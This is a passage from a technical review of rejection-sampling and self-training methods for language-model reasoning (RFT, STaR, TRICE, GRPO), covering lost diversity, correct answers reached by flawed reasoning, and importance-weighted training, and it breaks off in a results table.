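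Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 23.6% on three maths benchmarks before further training, 52.3% after RAFT and 56.3% after GRPO. Xiong and colleagues then added two standard corrections to RAFT, one that reweights samples produced by an earlier version of the model and one that caps the size of each update. With both, RAFT reached 56.1%. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the corrected version scored 27.6% and GRPO 28.4%. Most of the original gap on the Qwen model was therefore not due to GRPO's learning from failures.

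They also looked for the source of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce, an older and simpler algorithm that penalises every failed attempt. On the Llama model, most of the advantage came from ignoring problems on which every attempt was wrong. Rejection sampling also ignores these problems, because it keeps only correct attempts.

### Loss of diversity

Training only on successes may have a delayed cost. Xiong and colleagues tracked entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are:

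*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.50, while probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06 give about 0.23. The corrected RAFT learned faster than GRPO at first, but its entropy also fell much faster. After about 100 steps its progress slowed, and GRPO eventually overtook it. When the team changed the cap on updates so that entropy did not collapse, the later results improved. They concluded that failed attempts help keep a model exploring.

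A simple calculation illustrates how repetition could do this. Suppose a tenth of a model's correct solutions to some problem use an unusual approach. If the filter keeps four correct solutions, the chance that none of them uses it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Training then makes the common approaches more probable and the unusual one less likely to appear in the next round. What the model learns from other problems may counteract this drift, so the calculation shows only a tendency.

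Coverage might not reveal the loss, because it depends only on the acceptance rate (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026, *What pass@k Cannot Measure*). If two models solve a problem equally often, they have the same coverage at every *k*, even if one has a single way of solving it and the other has ten.

Their own results suggest the opposite of Xiong and colleagues'. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,500 GSM8K problems, sampling eight solutions to each and keeping only the shortest correct one. In all three runs, rejection sampling slightly raised the entropy and GRPO lowered it. Part of the difference is an artefact, because the GRPO models were more accurate and so gave fewer wrong answers, which add variety. But among correct solutions, the GRPO models' wording was still about 15% less varied.

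The two studies differ in model size, starting model, problem difficulty and length of training. Rath and colleagues also acknowledge that the literature has not even settled whether GRPO raises or lowers entropy. Xiong and colleagues' experiment is closer to repeated rounds of filtering, because their model kept training on its own successes until progress flattened. A single round can even increase the variety of a model's solutions. Yuan and colleagues found that models trained on their pooled solutions produced more distinct correct calculations on new test problems than models trained on human solutions alone.

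If the loss is real, one remedy is to choose varied training samples. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* prompts for different strategies instead of drawing every solution the same way. In competitive programming and story planning, the resulting models did better under repeated sampling and were better starting points for reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues applied a crude form of the same idea when they removed duplicates.

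### Using the failed attempts

Rejection sampling discards every wrong solution, although most contain some correct steps. *Self-Explore* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tries to find where each one goes wrong. The model writes four continuations from every step of a failed solution. The first step whose four continuations all fail to reach the right answer counts as the error. *Self-Explore* then trains the model to prefer a correct continuation over that step.

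After one pass of RFT, DeepSeekMath-7B scored 34.8% on MATH. Further training on pairs of correct and wrong whole solutions left it at 34.9%, whereas training on the located errors raised it to 37.7%. The labels are noisy, because if the model succeeds from a sound step only a fifth of the time, all four continuations will fail 41% of the time. Still, using up to 32 continuations per step for Mistral-7B brought no improvement over four.

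Deng and colleagues' method, TrajFusion, is simpler. It joins some wrong solutions and a correct one into a single training text, with a short remark between them that marks the previous attempt as mistaken. Out of 16 attempts at a problem, the number of wrong ones it includes is

min(*k*ₘₐₓ, ⌊*α* · *r* · *u*⌋)

where *r* is the share of attempts that failed, *u* is the number of different wrong answers, and *α* and *k*ₘₐₓ are settings. With *α* = 1, eight failures that reach four different wrong answers give 0.5 × 4 = 2. If no attempt fails, the number is zero and the example is ordinary RFT.

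Their comparison is fair in that the plain RFT baseline uses the same problems and correct solutions. With 100,000 problems, TrajFusion raised Llama 3 8B from 48.5% to 51.4% on MATH and raised its average over six benchmarks by 2 to 3 points. For DeepSeekMath-7B, the average gain was 2.1 points. Both the number and the kind of errors mattered. With the number held constant, using wrong solutions that reached different answers gave a MATH score 2.5 points higher than using wrong solutions that all reached the same answer.

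It is less clear why this works. The student may be learning to recognise mistakes, or to make several attempts in one response, which would give it more chances at test time. The fused examples are also longer, so the student trains on more text. The method does not improve coverage. Deng and colleagues had to drop every problem for which all 16 attempts failed, because there was no correct solution to end on.

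### Where RFT helps and where it does not

Base models made the largest recent gains, often by training on solutions from a stronger model. In Deng and colleagues' baseline, plain RFT on solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct raised Llama 3 8B's average score from 23.9% (measured with worked examples in the prompt) to just under 39%. Xiong and colleagues' base model more than doubled its score by training on its own correct solutions.

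Models that have already been fine-tuned benefit much less from training on their own samples. In Rath and colleagues' experiment, RFT lowered an instruction-tuned model's score by 1 to 2 points on GSM8K and by about 3 on the hardest MATH-500 problems. GRPO raised the GSM8K score by about 5 points and made no significant difference on the hard problems. Keeping only the shortest correct solution may have contributed to RFT's losses, so the result doesn't show that RFT is harmful in general.

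*Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure outside mathematics. Its models read a user's viewing history and 30 candidate videos, then write a rationale and a ranking. The correct answer is the one video the user is known to have engaged with. A first round of fine-tuning on rationales from Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had seen that answer, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's ranking score from 0.168 to 0.237. RFT then sampled eight responses per user and kept one that ranked the correct video first, but the score fell to 0.211. The score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model stayed level after RFT.

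Reinforcement learning from the same starting point raised the larger model's score to 0.277, but only with a graded reward, which gives full credit for ranking the right video first, 0.63 for second, and less down to fifth. When only first place earned a reward, the model scored 0.232, no better than before. The problem here seems to be less the filtering itself than the all-or-nothing test, which treats ranking the right video second the same as ranking it last.

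## Correct answers reached by wrong reasoning

The video-ranking test was too strict, but an answer checker can also be too lenient, accepting solutions that reach the correct answer by wrong reasoning. The training data doesn't distinguish these false positives from sound solutions, so the student model learns to imitate them too.

### Counting false positives by hand

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check model solutions to problems from MATH, AIME and Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions. The solutions came from Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters and maths-specialised Qwen models with up to 72 billion. Annotators read each solution that reached a correct answer step by step, and marked it as a false positive if it skipped essential steps or contained a logical error, a miscalculation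 or a misunderstood concept. They ignored slips that did not affect the answer.

In one AIME example, the 70B Llama model wrote seven steps with headings such as "Derive a formula" and "Simplify the formula", but never wrote a formula. It then gave the correct answer, 245. A 7B Qwen model was asked for the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It put the sum at about 3.32 instead of about 3.85, but still gave the correct answer, 3.

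For the largest Qwen model, the share of correct answers that were false positives was higher on harder benchmarks. On AIME, the general-purpose models had much higher false-positive rates than the maths models. Even the 1.5B Qwen model had a lower rate than the 70B Llama, which skipped steps and made logical errors more often.

Drawing more samples didn't eliminate false positives, meaning correct answers reached by wrong reasoning. Wang and colleagues tried picking the attempt that a reward model (a model trained to score solutions) rated highest, picking the answer with the highest total score across attempts, and two kinds of tree search that build a solution one step at a time. With every method, the accuracy measured by the answer checker still differed from the accuracy measured by the annotators. The difference was largest for the share of problems solved at least once in *N* attempts.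 Tong and colleagues used the same measure to estimate what DART-Math's generator could solve, so some of the problems they counted as solved may have had only false positives.

### Six types of false positive

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted false positives by what went wrong. The researchers collected four responses to each of 170 problems from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the categories, and four human annotators checked and applied them.

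| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then declares the rule true for all *n* | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct value after invalid working | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
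| Outcome irrelevance | Finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These errors differ a lot in seriousness. A teacher might forgive a missing check for zero. Wang and colleagues' annotators would have ignored most errors of the last type, so the two studies' rates are not comparable. A miracle step is worse, because the solution doesn't show a student how to reach the answer.

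In one such case, the model solved an equation to get *x* = −827 and then wrote *x* = 73, the correct answer. The numbers match a 2024 AIME problem about a town of 900 residents, which asks how many own all four items on a list. The residents' holdings add up to 2,024, with 437 people owning exactly two items and 234 owning exactly three. Subtracting everyone's extra items leaves one per resident:

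2,024 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3*x* = 900

This gives *x* = 73. The model had 3,600 on the right-hand side, which does give −827, but no step in its working leads from −827 to 73.

To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and listed its 64 most likely answers. Depending on the benchmark, the correct answer was on the list for 33% to 73% of problems. For problems where the model had produced miracle steps, the figure was 83%, compared with 63% for other false positives. AIME has a thousand possible answers, so a random list of 64 would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The team suspects that the model memorised many of the answers during pretraining, which would let it recall correct AIME answers even though lucky guesses are unlikely. They acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation.

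Stronger models also reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. The team picked 32 problems on which all of the small model's correct answers were false positives, and gave them to leading models of 2025. Annotators found unsound reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are not typical, because the team chose problems prone to false positives. The annotators also found o4-mini's solutions so terse that they were hard to judge.

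### Guessing and difficulty

The estimate of GPT-J's lucky guesses on CommonsenseQA is one case of a general formula. If a model truly solves a share *s* of questions and guesses at random among *m* options on the rest, the unsound share of the rationales that pass the checker is

((1 − *s*)/*m*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*m*)

For a model about as weak as GPT-J, with *s* = 0.2, the unsound share of correct answers is 44% with five choices and 67% with two. If the model solves 60% of the five-choice questions, guessing adds only 8 percentage points of accuracy, and the unsound share falls to 12%. The filter therefore works worst for weak models, which have the most to gain from training.

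*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of this formula, replacing 1/*m* with the probability that an unsound solution passes the checker. If that probability is only 1%, as it might be for open-ended maths, the unsound share of kept solutions is about 4% on a problem that the model solves soundly in 20% of attempts, and about 50% on one that it solves soundly in 1% of attempts.

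More attempts at one problem don't change the share of its passing solutions that are false positives, meaning they reach the correct answer by wrong reasoning. But a larger sampling budget brings in problems that the model almost never solves, and those have the highest shares. Rao and colleagues checked this by grouping problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one pass and one failure. Human experts then judged a random sample of the passing solutions and found false positives in 28% of those from problems that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. This fits what the STaR team saw at higher temperatures and adds to the doubts about the samples that DART-Math kept for its hardest problems.

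Two language models judging the same kind of solutions found at best about half as many false positives. An automated audit can therefore make a dataset look much cleaner than it is.

### Do false positives harm the student?

A false positive still ends in the right answer and often has a sensible layout, so training on it might do little damage. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested an extreme case by fine-tuning student models on reasoning that was wrong in every example.

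Bhambri and colleagues used questions that a reader can answer from a supplied text. One question asks where a man worked during his time at Haigazian University. The correct trace identifies the relation as "during" and cites the fact that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The incorrect trace has the same layout and ends in the same correct answer, but it identifies the wrong relation and cites an irrelevant fact. Because simple rules generated the traces, they could also check the student models' own traces automatically.

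| Dataset and student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO QA, Qwen3 1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO QA, Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI QA, Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI QA, Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

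Incorrect traces gave higher accuracy than correct ones in three of the seven comparisons. The team also reports that correct traces led to correct solutions on only 28% of test problems. That figure seems to be a share of all test problems, so it is low partly because the students often failed to write a correct trace.

The result is weak evidence about mathematics. Training on answers alone beat training on correct traces in five of the seven comparisons, so most of these tasks needed little written working, and a student could do well by ignoring the trace. Ignoring the trace is much harder when each line of a solution uses the result of the line before. Bhambri and colleagues limit their conclusions to this kind of question answering.

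The evidence from mathematics is thin. Rao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of passing and failing solutions, using a method that makes the first more probable relative to the second. When the pairs came from 2 attempts per problem, the model averaged 21.7% on five benchmarks. Using 16 attempts tripled the number of pairs, but the average fell to 20.7%. Passing solutions with wrong reasoning could explain the drop, but so could unstable training. According to the team, solutions that the model rarely writes require larger changes to the model, which can make training unstable.

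A flawed step may be useful if the training text later corrects it. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) started some solutions with a deliberate error and rewarded the model for reaching the right answer anyway. The model solved 41% of ordinary problems, the same as with normal reinforcement learning. When the solution started with an error, it solved 24%, compared with 19% for normal reinforcement learning, but with only 100 test problems that difference could be due to chance. False positives are different because their errors usually go uncorrected.

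### Better answers, worse explanations

Accuracy can also rise while the reasoning gets worse. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a stronger DeepSeek model's solutions to medical exam questions, keeping only those with correct answers. They then had another language model, Kimi K2.6, check each step of the fine-tuned model's reasoning for factual errors, ignoring tone and confidence.

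When the student took a majority vote over 64 attempts, its accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.4%, but the share of its steps that Kimi judged wrong also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%. Filtering the student's output by answer would not have removed the problem, because the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5% even on questions that the student got right both before and after training.

The error rates depend on the judge, but every judge the team tried found an increase after training. A clinical expert who reviewed 150 steps, without knowing which model wrote them, found errors in 27.4% of those from the model before training and 40.7% of those from the model after.

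Most of the newly correct answers were on questions where the right option had already been the student's second choice, so a small shift in probability was enough to change the vote. A correct explanation, by contrast, needs many separate facts. Jiang and colleagues think the student learned to write like an expert without learning the medicine.

The experiment does not show that false positives in the training data caused the decline. Kimi labelled only 17.3% of the teacher's steps wrong, a far smaller share than for the student, so the student cannot simply have been copying errors. Training a student on solutions with every step checked would test the explanation directly, but the team did not do this. The results do show that a rise in accuracy is not evidence that the student's rationales are fit to read or to train the next model.

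### Filtering by the reasoning

The obvious repair is to check the steps as well as the answer, and there are several ways to do it.

**Step-level reward models** score each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on human judgements, which are expensive. Labelling steps by their continuations, as *Self-Explore* does, is cheaper, but those continuations can be false positives too. Mang and colleagues compared an existing step-level model with two alternatives on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector catches most false positives and raises few false alarms. The step-level model scored 0.38, while a 4B Qwen model scored 0.55 when its prompt described the six types of error.

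Rubrics did better, with an F1 of 0.69. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each problem, and a 4B model learned to apply these schemes. The team then used the marks, instead of the correctness of the final answer, as the reward in reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, as judged by Gemini. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions were longer.

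The improvement appears smaller in the human labels. In the sample that annotators checked, 38% of the ordinary model's correct answers were false positives, against 33% of the rubric-trained model's. The rubric-trained model produced 304 sound solutions, compared with the ordinary model's 251, but it produced just as many unsound ones as the ordinary model.

Filtering data by these marks would reduce the problem but not eliminate it, since 17.6% of the solutions with full marks were still false positives. The method also depends on a strong outside model. The team had to drop problems on which Gemini disagreed with the reference answer, so the hardest problems may be the ones without a rubric. Using Gemini itself as the judge is more accurate and caught 295 of the 304 false positives that people had found, but it also rejected 93 of 555 sound solutions.

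**Agreement among samples** is a much simpler check. According to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), the makers of the maths dataset DeepMath-103K generated three solutions per problem and kept only problems where all three gave the same verifiable answer. This is good at removing lucky guesses. If a model solves 20% of five-choice questions and guesses on the rest, requiring three correct answers in a row reduces the share of kept solutions with unsound reasoning from 44% to 3%. With two choices, the share falls only from 67% to 33%.

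This assumes that the guesses are independent. If the model has memorised the answer or makes the same false assumption every time, all three attempts will agree. Requiring agreement also discards hard problems. A problem with an acceptance rate of 0.5 survives 12.5% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.05 survives about once in 8,000 times.

Rao and colleagues avoid relying on rare successes. The model makes two attempts at each problem, and if both fail, it is shown the answer and asked to correct one of them. The method then deletes the final answer from the correction and keeps the reasoning only if the model can recover the answer from it. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 22.2% this way, against 20.7% with 16 attempts, and the method used about a fifth of the compute. But two attempts without any correction had already reached 21.7%, so most of the gain came from sampling less. Bad reasoning can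 also pass the check easily, since a miracle step (an unjustified jump to the right answer) just before the final line would give the answer away.

### Which tasks remain exposed

Correct answers to yes-or-no questions and short multiple-choice tests are the most likely to be guesses, especially when the generator is weak. In mathematics, the risk of reaching a correct answer by wrong reasoning is greatest for problems the model rarely solves and for published problems whose answers it may have memorised.

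Medicine is prone to this problem for a different reason. A diagnosis is a few words long, but the explanation contains many claims that checking the diagnosis does not test. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their experiment on grade-school science questions, where short explanations are closely tied to the answers, the step error rate barely changed, from 9.2% to 8.6%. On GSM8K it rose from 6.7% to 11.3%, a much smaller increase than in medicine. A weak student, Mistral-7B, gave better answers to the medical questions, and its step error rate also fell, from 56.5% to 49.1%.

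In programming, the risk of accepting a flawed solution depends on the tests, and developers can add more. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that extra generated tests cut the average false-positive rate on 257 problems from 8.27% to 2.11%. The extra tests also rejected some correct programs, so the developers dropped any problem that lost more than a quarter of its correct solutions.

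## TRICE and the distribution that both methods try to sample

In 2023, Phan and colleagues identified the distribution that solutions passing an answer checker come from. They treated the rationale as a hidden variable, because the training data contains the question and the answer but not the reasoning between them. They then adapted for language models an established statistical method of learning from incomplete data, and called the result TRICE, for "Tuning Rationales with Independence-Chain Expectation-maximization".

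### The rationale as a hidden variable

A model can reach the correct answer *y* through many different rationales. Its overall probability of getting there is a sum over every possible rationale *z*:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) · *c*(*z*, *y*)

The answer checker *c*(*z*, *y*) equals 1 if the rationale ends in the correct answer and 0 otherwise, which assumes that a program can extract the answer from the rationale. The sum is therefore the acceptance rate *a*.

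TRICE tries to increase log *p*(*y* | *x*), averaged over the training problems. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, and the checker doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so for one problem

∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *c*(*z*, *y*) · ∇*p*(*z* | *x*) / *p*(*y* | *x*)

As in the policy gradient for STaR, ∇*p* equals *p* times ∇ log *p*. Substituting this gives

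∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ [*c*(*z*, *y*) · *p*(*z* | *x*) / *p*(*y* | *x*)] · ∇ log *p*(*z* | *x*)

By Bayes' rule, the part in square brackets is *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*), the posterior over rationales. It is the probability that the model wrote *z*, given that its answer was right. Rationales with wrong answers have a posterior probability of zero. The rest keep their relative proportions, and dividing by *a* makes their probabilities add up to 1.

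Ordinary fine-tuning on a rationale *z* follows the gradient ∇ log *p*(*z* | *x*). If a developer samples rationales from the posterior and fine-tunes on them, the average update is therefore in the direction that raises log *a* fastest.

### Rejection sampling draws from the posterior

Computing the posterior directly requires summing over every possible rationale, which rejection sampling avoids. The chance that an answer-blind attempt is *z* and passes the checker is *p*(*z* | *x*) · *c*(*z*, *y*). A share *a* of all attempts pass, so *z* appears among them with probability *p*(*z* | *x*) · *c*(*z*, *y*) / *a*, which is exactly its posterior probability. A low acceptance rate therefore slows the method without distorting the sample.

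This result holds only if the generator samples at a temperature of 1 and every solution that passes is kept, and developers often break these conditions. STaR decodes greedily instead of sampling. RFT samples at a temperature of 0.7, which favours the generator's more probable solutions, and then removes duplicates, which has the opposite effect. A student trained on another model's solutions learns that model's posterior, not its own.

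Rejection sampling is also exact only within one problem. If every problem gets the same number of attempts, each problem's influence is proportional to its acceptance rate, which is the imbalance DART-Math set out to correct. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (*Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, 2025) derive this for rejection-sampling fine-tuning and describe it as a bias toward easy questions. Phan and colleagues make the same point about STaR, whose policy gradient is ∇*a*, which equals *a* times ∇ log *a*. The factor *a* is small for a hard problem, so the model may effectively stop learning from it.

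A small change to the averaging reduces this bias. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the update for each problem is the sum over its successful attempts divided by the number of successes, not by the number of attempts. The paper relates the two through a series:

log *a* = −Σₖ (1 − *a*)ᵏ / *k*

where (1 − *a*)ᵏ is the chance that *k* attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers optimises only the *k* = 1 term. Dividing by the successes among *N* attempts optimises the first *N* terms. A problem's influence then equals its chance of at least one success:

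| Acceptance rate | Influence, all successes kept | Influence, successes averaged over 16 attempts | Influence under log *p*(*y* \| *x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 1 |

Models trained with this change were up to 20 times as efficient as those trained with GRPO when sampled repeatedly at test time. DART-Math's Uniform scheme gets a similar result by sampling until each problem has 40 correct solutions, which gives every problem the same influence.

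Equal influence may not be the right goal, though. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), the logarithm is naturally interpreted as maximum likelihood only if each problem has a single correct answer, and it is unclear whether it has a rigorous justification otherwise. The logarithm also gives more influence to problems the model rarely solves, where kept solutions are more likely to be false positives.

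### What a prompt containing the answer samples instead

Answer-conditioned rationalisation puts the answer in the prompt and keeps what the model writes next, which is a sample from *q*(*z* | *x*, *y*). The posterior has similar notation, but it is the distribution of solutions the model writes without seeing the answer, after the failures are discarded. The two can differ because a language model has presumably read plenty of text in which an explanation follows a stated answer, such as answer keys, and its imitation of that text need not match its own successful attempts.

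Papers often conflate the answer-prompted distribution with the posterior. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), for example, calls the answer-prompted distribution the posterior. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *In-Token Rationality Optimization*. They prove the gradient identity above, then substitute an "estimated posterior", the model prompted with both question and answer, because they consider direct sampling from the true posterior infeasible. But filtering answer-blind attempts does sample from the true posterior, provided the model sometimes succeeds.

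The correction that STaR leaves out is an importance weight on each sample:

*w*(*z*) = *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*) / *q*(*z* | *x*, *y*)

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5% of the attempts it makes without seeing the answer. The percentages below are invented, and each weight is the value in the posterior column divided by the value in the prompted column.

| Kind of text | Answer-blind attempts | Posterior | Prompted generator | Weight |
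|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 4% | 80% | 25% | 3.2 |
| Right by luck | 0.95% | 19% | 5% | 3.8 |
| States the answer first, then justifies it | 0.05% | 1% | 70% | 0.014 |
| Wrong answer | 95% | 0% | 0% | – |

Every text from this prompted generator passes the checker, but 70% are justifications, which make up only 1% of the model's own correct attempts. Fine-tuning without weights would therefore teach the student mostly to state an answer and defend it, which doesn't help when it doesn't already have the answer. With the weights, 100 prompted texts would count as 80 sound derivations (25 × 3.2), 19 lucky ones (5 × 3.8) and 1 justification (70 × 0.014).

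The theory shows only that the unweighted update no longer follows the gradient of log *p*(*y* | *x*), not that unweighted training is harmful. Students often benefit from a stronger teacher's solutions, which don't come from the student's posterior either. But accuracy did suffer in the controlled comparison by Lee and colleagues, where training on answer-conditioned solutions gave 78.9% on MATH-500 and training on answer-blind ones gave 95.1%.

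The example also shows why researchers keep trying to use the hint. A hundred answer-blind attempts at this problem yield about five usable rationales. A hundred texts generated with the hint and correctly weighted would be equivalent to about 30, by the effective sample size formula, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

### The trouble with importance weights

Correct weights are very hard to get for real text. A rationale's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its weight is a product of ratios *p*/*q*, one per token. Most of these ratios are slightly below 1, because the generator tends to choose tokens that are more probable under *q* than under *p*. If every ratio were 0.98, a rationale of 50 tokens would get a weight of 0.36 and one of 300 tokens a weight of 0.002. In theory, a few rationales with enormous weights balance this out, but they are so rare that a small sample will probably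 contain none.

Phan and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried reweighted wake-sleep, an existing method that trains both the model and an answer-prompted "guide" on weighted samples. Short rationales got the highest weights, so both learned to write shorter and shorter ones, and some runs ended with empty rationales.

Careful tuning sometimes prevented the shrinking, but the guide then learned to produce nearly the same reasoning as the unaided model, mistakes included, and add the correct answer at the end. In one GSM8K problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The guide calculated a loss of $10,000, as the unaided model did, and then gave the correct answer, a profit of $70,000. Phan and colleagues measured the difference between the guide and the unaided model using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.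 It averaged 0.61 for the reasoning and 42.5 for the final answer, so the guide had barely changed its reasoning to fit the answer.

Later methods accept some error to make the weights more manageable. Zhou and colleagues replace the product of ratios with its geometric mean, which is 0.98 in the example above whatever the length. They also train the hinted generator to match the posterior before using it. Their version of Qwen3-4B averaged 55.7% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 48.2% when the generator had no hint and 51.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset. This is good evidence that an answer in the prompt can help if the generator has been trained to use it and the training corrects for it. But the dataset also contained reasoning by much larger models, so the result doesn't show what a model could do with only its own solutions.

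Wen and colleagues sample from both distributions by randomly choosing whether to include the answer in the prompt for each training example. The weights then steer training toward an even mixture of the two. They argue that training only on answer-prompted text is risky, even with a penalty that keeps it close to answer-blind text. The penalty discourages text that the unaided model would rarely produce, but it doesn't ensure that the generator covers everything the unaided model might produce, so the student's training could miss some lines of reasoning it will use when no answer is available. Their method improved on the base model by 12.4% and on the best competing method without an answer checker by 2.3%.

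Zhu and colleagues apply weights in the opposite direction. They keep correct answer-blind rationales and sample five candidate tokens at each position. Each candidate's weight is its probability with the answer in the prompt divided by its probability without it, capped at 200. This moves the model toward *q* one token at a time, within rationales it produced without seeing the answer. Qwen3-4B's average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 32.9% to 39.6%, compared with 36.2% for GRPO and 36.5% for the corrected version of RAFT. So the answer-prompted distribution does contain useful information, and the danger seems to lie more in copying whole rationales from it.

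*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) instead trains a model to match the posterior and uses it as the sampler. Phan and colleagues avoided importance weights.

### STaR as biased expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation first uses the current model to fill in the missing data from its posterior, then refits the model to the completed data, and repeats. If both steps are exact, the log-likelihood never falls from one round to the next. Singh and colleagues describe their method in these terms, with sampling and filtering as the first step and fine-tuning as the second. They also treat RFT as a single round of this procedure.

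STaR has the same two steps, but the rationales it fills in are biased because neither its greedy decoding nor its unweighted rationalisations sample from the posterior. It also drops any problem for which rationalisation fails.

Phan and colleagues also identify a bias toward old rationales, because STaR trains for many steps on a fixed set before writing new ones. When they ran their adaptation of STaR on 27 small tasks, the final training loss was below 0.06 per rationale on every task. A loss of 0.06 corresponds to a probability of about 94% of reproducing a whole rationale word for word. Greedy decoding will then return the same text in the next round, so the model gets no new rationales to train on.

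### How TRICE works

TRICE replaces STaR's rounds with continuous updates and a memory.

1. The memory starts with one rationale per training problem. The guide, which is the same model with the answer in its prompt, writes these.
2. At each training step, the current model makes one new attempt at each problem in a small batch. It samples at a temperature of 1 and does not see the answer.
3. A correct attempt replaces the rationale in memory. If the attempt is wrong, the old rationale stays.
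4. The model trains on the correct rationales now in memory. Problems that still have none are skipped.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat with the next batch.

The replacement rule comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a difficult distribution through a long series of random replacements. Phan and colleagues also describe it more simply, as rejection sampling that keeps the old sample when the new one fails. A problem with an acceptance rate of 5% gets a new rationale about once in 20 visits. Between replacements, its rationale comes from an earlier version of the model, which introduces some bias. The bias shrinks as the model improves and replacements become more frequent.

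The guide provides only a starting rationale, which is replaced at the model's first success, but that success can take a long time. On a typical task with 150 training questions, Phan and colleagues' settings give each question about 107 visits. If a question's acceptance rate stayed at 5%, the guide's rationale would remain to the end only 0.4% of the time. At 1%, it would remain 34% of the time, and the model would have trained on it at every visit. TRICE therefore reduces the influence of answer-conditioned text least on problems the model rarely solves, where rescue matters most.

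On GSM8K, Phan and colleagues didn't show the guide the answer. Showing it had slowed convergence and worsened results, possibly because it encouraged untrustworthy explanations.

### Learning from failed attempts

The version of TRICE described so far learns only from correct rationales. The full version also uses incorrect ones, through a control variate, a quantity whose average is zero. Subtracting it from an estimate doesn't change the estimate's average but can reduce its random variation.

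The control variate here is *β* times ∇ log *p*(*z̃* | *x*), where *z̃* is the new attempt. Its average is zero because a model's probabilities always add up to 1, so making some texts more likely must make others less likely. For each problem, *β* is the share of the other problems in the batch whose new attempts were correct, counting only those with a correct rationale in memory. Two cases follow:

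- If the new attempt is correct, it is also the rationale in memory, and its weight falls from 1 to 1 − *β*.
- If the new attempt is wrong, the model moves toward the stored rationale with a weight of 1 and away from the failed attempt with a weight of *β*.

Early in training, *β* might be 0.05, which gives a correct attempt a weight of 0.95 and a failure a weight of −0.05. Once the model gets nine problems in ten right, a correct attempt has a weight of only 0.1. A failure then has a weight of −0.9, and the update also includes the stored success at full weight. Phan and colleagues prove that the random variation in the updates approaches zero as accuracy on the training problems approaches 100%.

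Unlike GRPO, TRICE can therefore learn from a problem even when every new attempt fails, as long as its memory contains one earlier success.

### The results

Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains only a sequence of vectors placed before the prompt. They evaluated it on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 tasks including logic, word sorting and film recommendation. Most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks had 150 training questions and 100 test questions.

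| Training method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 70.4% | 19.4% |
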